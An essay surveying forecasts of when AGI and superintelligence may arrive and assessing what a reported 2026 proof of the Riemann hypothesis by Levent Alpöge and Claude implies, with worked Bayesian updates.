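Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, has separate questions for two kinds of AGI. A "weakly general" system has to pass a conversation test, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game, among other things. In spring 2026, the median forecast for such a system was 11 April 2028. *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* has harder requirements, and its median forecast in March was September 2032. The system must hold a two-hour conversation in text, images and audio with judges trying to expose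 it as a machine. It must also control a robot well enough to assemble a model car, which most definitions of AGI don't require.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

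Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks some of them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), AI that can do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of the fourth survey, which the group conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

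The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, predicts a series of stages instead of a single date for AGI. The first is an Automated Coder, which is so good that a leading laboratory would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second, forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), is a Superhuman AI Researcher, at which point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The third is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which at least matches the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

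| Forecast | Who and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | About 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Expert panel, April and May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | Part of a survey of 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | 50% by 2042 |
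| AI Impacts, every occupation | Part of the same survey | 50% by 2098 |
| Lifland and colleagues, Superhuman AI Researcher | The project's forecasters, November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, TED-AI | The same forecasters | 35–65% before 2028 |

The panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying by the 80 per cent chance that AGI arrives before 2100 gives unconditional chances of about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. The unconditional chance therefore reaches one half in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

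Only about 10 per cent of the researchers invited to the AI Impacts survey replied, and Portfolio notes that the survey probably underrepresents staff at leading AI companies, who now publish less. Its answers also predate nearly two years of progress.

### How much of the spread comes from wording

The forecasts in the table range from 2027 to 2098, and one difference in wording accounts for 56 of those years. In a single survey, AI Impacts asked the same population of researchers one question about tasks and another about occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but the researchers put it 56 years later. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people think of nurses and plumbers when they read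 "occupation" and of computer work when they read "task".

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. A survey can ask for the year in which the chance of AGI reaches 50 per cent, or for the chance that AGI will exist by a given year. Sarma and colleagues found that different framings can move estimates for the same definition by 10 to 15 years. They also distinguish between when a capability first exists, when widely available products use it, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

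Even the choice of average can change a forecast. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* is a prediction market that uses the Metaculus criteria, and it gave an expected date of 2036. That date is a mean, so a small chance of a date near 2100 makes it noticeably later but would hardly affect a median.

The expert panel's members estimate the chance that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, because someone has to be able to score the answer. Panellists who are sure that AGI will come but expect their colleagues to deny it should therefore give a low number. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argued that people probably misread another question about agreement among the panel as a direct question about AI progress. The institute clarified its wording but maintained that its main findings held.

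Some forecasts are too vague to compare with others. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to score the prediction fairly.

But the wording of the definitions doesn't fully explain the gap between the forecasts. TED-AI is a harder target in ability than the expert panel's AGI, because it has to match the best professionals rather than beat the 90th percentile. Yet the AI Futures Project gives TED-AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028, while the panel's answers imply about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. The panel's conditions about price and availability might explain a delay of a few years, but not of more than a decade. The panel also answered six months before METR's report on faster research at Anthropic,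 which was the main reason for the AI Futures Project's new forecast.

Readers of that report still disagree. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50 per cent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks forecasts of short timelines rely too much on tidy test tasks. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of real tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts imply. His data come mostly from OpenAI and Google, and METR's come from Anthropic, so both sets could be accurate for the companies they cover.

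### How long the step to superintelligence might take

Few forecasts cover both AGI and superintelligence. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) is a Metaculus question about the time from weak AGI to superintelligence. It defines a superintelligence as a system that can do anything people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them. In autumn 2025, the median forecast among 332 forecasters was 32.6 months. The median for a "superintelligent oracle", a more limited system that answers questions, was 22.4 months.

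The median forecast is under three years, but it is very uncertain. An earlier version of the forecast in Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), with a median of 29.9 months, gave a 25 per cent chance of less than about eight months, a 25 per cent chance of more than ten years, and a 12 per cent chance of more than 50 years. Quoting only the median leaves out the possibilities that society has almost no time to prepare or that it has decades.

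The median date for weakly general AI is August 2028. Adding the median interval of 32.6 months gives May 2031 for superintelligence, well over a year before the October 2032 median for general AI. Superintelligence would therefore seem to arrive before AGI, even though it has to meet a higher standard.

This is partly because different people answered the questions at different times, and partly because medians can't simply be added. Suppose each of two independent stages has a 60 per cent chance of taking one year and a 40 per cent chance of taking ten. The median for each stage is one year, so adding the medians gives two years. But there is only a 36 per cent chance that both stages take one year, so the median for the whole process is 11 years. When delays can be very long, adding medians usually gives a date that is too early.

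In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the median researcher gave a 60 per cent chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 30 years of HLMI. This implies a much slower transition than the Metaculus forecast, even though it starts from a more advanced level of AI. The researchers answered before ChatGPT came out, so their view may have changed.

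The AI Futures Project expects a much shorter interval. Suppose a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 70 per cent chance of arriving before 2028 and TED-AI has a 50 per cent chance, the middle of the project's range. Dividing 50 by 70 gives a 71 per cent chance that TED-AI also arrives before 2028 if the AI researcher does. TED-AI would come close to superintelligence if superintelligence is measured against individuals, but not if it is measured against large organisations. The Superhuman AI Researcher might not be an AGI, so the time between these two stages isn't the interval from AGI to superintelligence.

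### How earlier forecasts fared

Most forecasts of AGI haven't reached their deadlines, so the record mostly concerns smaller predictions. Some of the early failures were too optimistic about speed. In 2018 the American public gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance by 2026, according to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, and no such system exists. One such miss isn't much of a failure, since half of all 50 per cent forecasts should miss. Elon Musk made a more definite prediction, that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

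AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that only one of five settled predictions had come true, the one about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The site chooses the loudest predictions, so this isn't a fair sample of forecasters.

The Metaculus date for weakly general AI has also moved later. The median was December 2026 in an early version of the forecast, May 2027 in a version from about mid-2025, and August 2028 by July 2026. The date moved later even though models were improving quickly, perhaps because the question requires one system to pass several specific tests that few people have a reason to run.

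Forecasts for more capable systems have mostly moved earlier. In 2020, the Metaculus median for general AI was about 2070. AI Impacts' date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest, eight years later, so the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18. This differs from the old tendency, described by Sarma and colleagues, to place AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when the forecast is made.

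Progress has also outrun several recent forecasts. In spring 2026, the expert panel's three groups predicted that the longest 80 per cent time horizon at the end of the year would be between 3 and 3.5 hours. Three days before that survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a 60 per cent median chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about a year later. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic was well above that range.

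Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. Company leaders had expected slightly faster progress, and things they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months. This is one person's assessment of a period of unusually fast progress, so it is weak evidence that the next forecasts will also be too slow, but it is a good reason not to assume that a cautious forecast is the safe one.

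The history of *AI 2027* shows how unstable these forecasts can be. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in *AI 2027* a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later because much of the probability was spread over many later years. By November 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to a later date, and Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, declared that AGI wasn't coming in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later found, in a review that Second Thoughts discusses, that AI was speeding up research by only 17 per cent as much as they had predicted for that point. By November 2026 they estimated, from METR's report, that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

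Such a large reversal means the old estimate, the new one or both contained large errors. METR's range for the total acceleration is wide enough to change the forecast again. Other predictions will soon provide a clearer test. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made that prediction more specific and gave it about a 6 per cent chance.

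### What forecasts assume about the method

Metaculus, AI Impacts and the expert panel ask when a system will exist, not how developers will build it, so a system with no connection to language models would count. Their forecasts therefore set an upper limit on the chance that language models lead to AGI by a given date, but can't show how far below that limit the true chance is.

Forecasting models make stronger assumptions. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast when developers would have enough computing power to match the human brain's estimated capacity, with a median of about 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that newer data on compute and efficiency move the result to around 2030. Cotra's approach assumes that enough compute and suitable algorithms will suffice, whether or not the system is a language model. The AI Futures Project's forecast relies more directly on present systems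 because it extrapolates their effect on AI research. It would be much too early if present methods reached a limit.

That forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 70 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown that would delay it beyond 2027, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore disagree about whether it is likely to arrive in 2027, because they expect different chances of a slowdown.

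According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22 per cent of the researchers thought AGI already existed, and another 44 per cent expected it within five years. Only 6 per cent thought superintelligence existed. Yet 52 per cent thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, while 19 per cent thought current methods were sufficient and 26 per cent thought they might be.

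Sixty-eight of the 103 researchers thought AGI was already here or would come within five years, and 54 thought it needed a breakthrough, so at least 19 must have believed both. They may expect the breakthrough soon, or think it has already happened. A researcher who doubts current methods may therefore still forecast AGI soon, so an early forecast isn't necessarily a sign of confidence in language models. The sample is small, and at least three researchers said that AGI already existed without saying that current methods were sufficient to build it.

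## The procedure applied to the Riemann hypothesis proof

Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. The Metaculus forecast was in the 2040s in July and 2035 a week before the announcement. Mowshowitz also reports that Claude estimated a 0.05 per cent chance of a proof within 40 days. The proof's implications for AGI or superintelligence depend partly on how Alpöge and Claude found it.

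### The proof and its status

The zeta function turns one complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part, into another. The Riemann hypothesis states that the function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at numbers whose real part is 1/2. This limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for estimating their number is wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

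On 20 November 2026, Alpöge published a four-page note on his website with links to the Lean files. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function.

A small program called the kernel checks each step of a Lean proof. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers used on this proof have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect argument. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that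 all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Lean can't check whether the statement at the top of a file correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. But *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis for the mathlib library, so Alpöge and Claude didn't have to write their own. Two independent tools confirmed that their theorem matched the library's version, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

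By early December nobody had reported a serious error in the proof. The Week reported on 4 December that the Clay Mathematics Institute hadn't decided whether to award its prize for the problem. The institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

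Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, may have a second proof. He had worked on the problem for almost 12 years without AI, and his 940-page draft became public on the same day. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps, but Masullo said it was in no state for submission, according to the press report in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. His approach is completely different from Alpöge and Claude's. Until he finishes the draft and others check it, it is much weaker evidence than a proof that several kernels have accepted.

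### How Alpöge and Claude divided the work

The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar problem in a simpler branch of mathematics. Put simply, his method shows that an equation has few solutions by constructing a polynomial that is zero $m$ times over at every solution. For example, $(x-2)^3$ is zero three times over at $x=2$. A polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ zeros, counting repeats, so the equation has at most $d/m$ solutions. Checking for repeats requires differentiation, and there is no ordinary way to differentiate a whole number.

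Alpöge recognised an argument in OpenAI's published results as Stepanov's method without the repeats. He writes that he had the idea of combining two approaches from a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for whole numbers. There they imitated the repeats with a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude suggested that a sum over the primes up to $X$ needs a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, or 1,000 if $X$ is a million, which Alpöge found astonishing. He says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics. The work lasted from 6 October to 16 November.

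Anyone can verify the proof by running the checkers, but there is no such check on Alpöge's account of who did what, and he works for the company that sells Claude. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role, and compared him and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Alpöge was unusually well prepared. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that after graduating from Harvard in 2014, he told an interviewer that his dream was to solve the Riemann hypothesis.

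### The results that came before it

AI had been improving quickly at mathematics for more than a year. In July 2025, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5 per cent. Fourteen months later, Astra scored 98 per cent on a corrected version of the test. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In July 2026, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports.

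Anthropic also asked an unreleased version of Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. It failed but improved a known bound in a related problem from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* says the model explored 650 unsuccessful ideas first. Anthropic didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged in August that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved.

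In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The model took 88 hours, according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took on the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related problem. OpenAI denied this. In October the company released more than 700 results at once. One was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that rules out zeros in part of the region where they could lie. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) cites an OpenAI preprint that rules out zeros with a real part above 7/8, whereas the full hypothesis rules out any above 1/2.

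Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, called this result a colossal shock and the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking". So even someone who had followed the earlier steps saw the proof as a large one.

### Two readings of the proof

Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He compares the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. Nobody can make a bomb from it directly, but the same process could produce weapons-grade material.

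He also has a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking. There are thousands of open problems, so an AI that could solve only the few that suited it would still produce an impressive list. But people named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign long before any AI could attempt it, so they could not have chosen it because a model had solved it.

His inference from mathematics to AI research is less secure, because results in AI research are harder to check. Lean can check a proof in minutes or hours and is very unlikely to accept an invalid one, whereas AI training experiments are slow and their scores can mislead.

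The opposing reading is that the skill behind the proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code. Understanding AI considers this possible, but also notes that proving the hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical optimisation that improves AI models. The rise in GDPval-AA ratings is some evidence against this reading, but nobody has published results on ordinary planning or judgement for the version of Claude behind the proof.

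Wang's argument that the Riemann hypothesis is harder than almost anything else doesn't settle this, because difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for AI, as the contrast between Olympiad problems and telling the time showed. Experimentation, which he treats as a secondary obstacle, may be what limits AI research most.

### Objections about understanding

Some mathematicians don't think the proof is the kind of success they wanted. Terence Tao, who had suggested in October that people and AI might prove the hypothesis by 2050, compared the work to strip-mining. He said mathematicians had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from it, according to The New Indian Express's *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. The same article quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that the measure of success is whether mathematicians help people understand and think more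 clearly. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge didn't fully understand.

People have started to close this gap. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the proof from about 17 million lines to 76,000. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that on 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley published a six-page note on the central argument. Her note isn't a complete human-readable proof, and Rubinstein's 265-page guide from November depends on thirteen statements that it doesn't fully prove. Two other accounts are more than 1,000 pages each, but AI wrote much of them and no independent mathematician had reviewed them in full by about 1 December, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

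These objections mostly concern the proof's value to mathematics and do not show that Claude lacked the ability to find it. But explaining an argument well is also an ability, and Claude's first attempt was poor. Alpöge writes that Claude's first write-up began by observing that a number other than 1/2 must be greater or less than 1/2. A good mathematician would know that no reader of such a proof needs this explained. The much shorter version five days later suggests that the weakness wasn't permanent, though Sernau and his colleagues also worked on that version.

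### From the thresholds to the missing abilities

Language models were already strong at mathematics, so the proof barely affects whether Claude meets a definition of AGI. It is more relevant to superintelligence, since generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis. However, many experts spent little time on it because they saw no clear way to begin.

If Masullo's draft is correct, one person could prove the hypothesis without AI, so the proof was within human ability and Claude's main advantage was speed. Six weeks is about a hundredth of 12 years, though this comparison leaves out the years Alpöge spent preparing. If the draft fails, there is a better case that the problem was beyond any individual working alone.

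The evidence is broad within mathematics. The proof combines ideas from several parts of number theory, and OpenAI's October release added hundreds of results. But these results all involve the same kind of work and often the same checker, so the October release adds little to the proof as evidence about whether AI can manage a hospital ward.

It is hard to say how much of the success came from the model. The failed attempt in the summer is the closest thing to a control experiment, but too much had changed by November. Alpöge was guiding the work, OpenAI had published a useful argument, and Claude may have been a better model running with more computation. Anthropic hasn't published enough to separate the effects of training from those of the harness.

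Lean, the proof checker, caught mistakes but couldn't suggest an approach. Claude can write very long Lean proofs when someone else has supplied the mathematics. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely by itself, turned the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. The Riemann proof is therefore impressive because it required finding a new argument, not because it runs to 17 million lines.

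This makes it harder to argue that language models can't generalise beyond their training data, since Claude had no proof of the hypothesis to learn from. It is less clear whether the result counts against the claim that they can't invent new concepts. Tao said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. What has emerged so far looks more like a connection, since Stepanov's method and theta lifts both existed already. But Keating's first impression was that the ideas were completely different from those in the quasi-Riemann proof, and mathematicians may yet find a new concept among them.

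The proof doesn't weaken either of the two strongest remaining arguments against language models. Claude worked on one project for six weeks, but that isn't evidence of continual learning. A Lean library can serve as its memory, because a system can reuse a proven result without remembering how it was proved. The proof also doesn't show that a model can learn from as little data as a person.

### A Bayesian calculation

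An invented example shows how much the proof might change someone's mind. Suppose they start with a 50 per cent chance that the present recipe is sufficient for AGI. They think a proof by this date was 50 per cent likely if the recipe is sufficient and 20 per cent likely if it isn't. The odds after the proof are

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.5}{0.2} = 2.5$$

Odds of 2.5 to 1 correspond to a probability of 2.5/3.5, or about 71 per cent. Someone who started at 20 per cent would rise to 38, and someone who started at 80 would rise to 91. If the proof had been 5 per cent likely in one case and 2 per cent in the other, the results would be the same, even though the proof would have been much more surprising.

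The 20 per cent estimate is the most open to dispute. Someone who thinks mathematics suits language models unusually well might put it at 40 per cent, and the proof would then raise the chance that the recipe is sufficient only from 50 to 56 per cent.

Repeating the calculation for every mathematical result of 2026 would also be a mistake, because the results are not independent. If three results were independent and each multiplied the odds by 2.5, they would raise an even chance to 94 per cent. But after Navier-Stokes and the October release, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was more likely whether or not the recipe is sufficient for AGI. Suppose those earlier results had already raised the odds to 2.5, and the proof was then 60 per cent likely if the recipe is sufficient and 50 per cent likely if it is not. The proof would raise the odds only to 3, or 75 per cent.

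The effect on superintelligence can be different. Suppose the same person divides the 50 per cent chance that the recipe is sufficient for AGI into two possibilities: it stops before superintelligence, or it goes all the way. They think the proof was more likely in the second case:

| Where the present recipe leads | Chance before | Chance of the proof in this case | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
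| Not as far as AGI | 50% | 20% | 29% |
| To AGI but not superintelligence | 30% | 40% | 34% |
| To superintelligence | 20% | 65% | 37% |

The chance of reaching at least AGI still rises from 50 to 71 per cent, because the average chance of the proof in the last two rows is 50 per cent. The chance of superintelligence rises from 20 to 37 per cent, a smaller increase in percentage points but a larger one in proportion. If the proof had been equally likely in both rows, the chance of superintelligence would have risen to only 29 per cent, solely because AGI had become more likely.

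There are reasons to expect those rows to differ. Superintelligence requires abilities far above the human level, and the proof is better evidence of such an ability than of breadth. Mathematical skill might also help AI systems improve their successors. But the abilities a recipe needs to go beyond AGI may depend on experiments in the physical world, where nothing checks results the way Lean checks proofs. Someone who expects this to be the main obstacle should set the last two likelihoods closer together.

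### Observations that would separate the readings

If Yudkowsky is right, the next large gains should appear in other work with good tests, such as designing chips and making AI training more efficient. AI research should also keep speeding up, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, without needing proportionally more chips or staff. If models keep solving famous mathematical problems while progress in those fields stays ordinary, the proof probably depended more on features of mathematics than on a method that works on anything testable.

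The opposing reading predicts that the model's skill in mathematics won't carry over to untestable work. Anthropic could check this by giving the version of Claude behind the proof and an older version the same ordinary projects, with real clients and changing instructions, and asking people to judge the results without knowing which model produced them. If the newer version is far better at mathematics but no better at these projects, its skill hasn't carried over. A large improvement on the projects would count against this reading, especially if Anthropic hadn't trained the model on similar ones.

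Anthropic could also test how much the proof depended on Alpöge by giving the same model other major open problems, some with an expert guide and some without. Success without a guide would be better evidence of progress towards AGI, because an AGI shouldn't need someone to find the promising approach for it. If only the guided attempts succeeded, AI could still speed up research a great deal, but how much would depend on how many people could do what Alpöge did.
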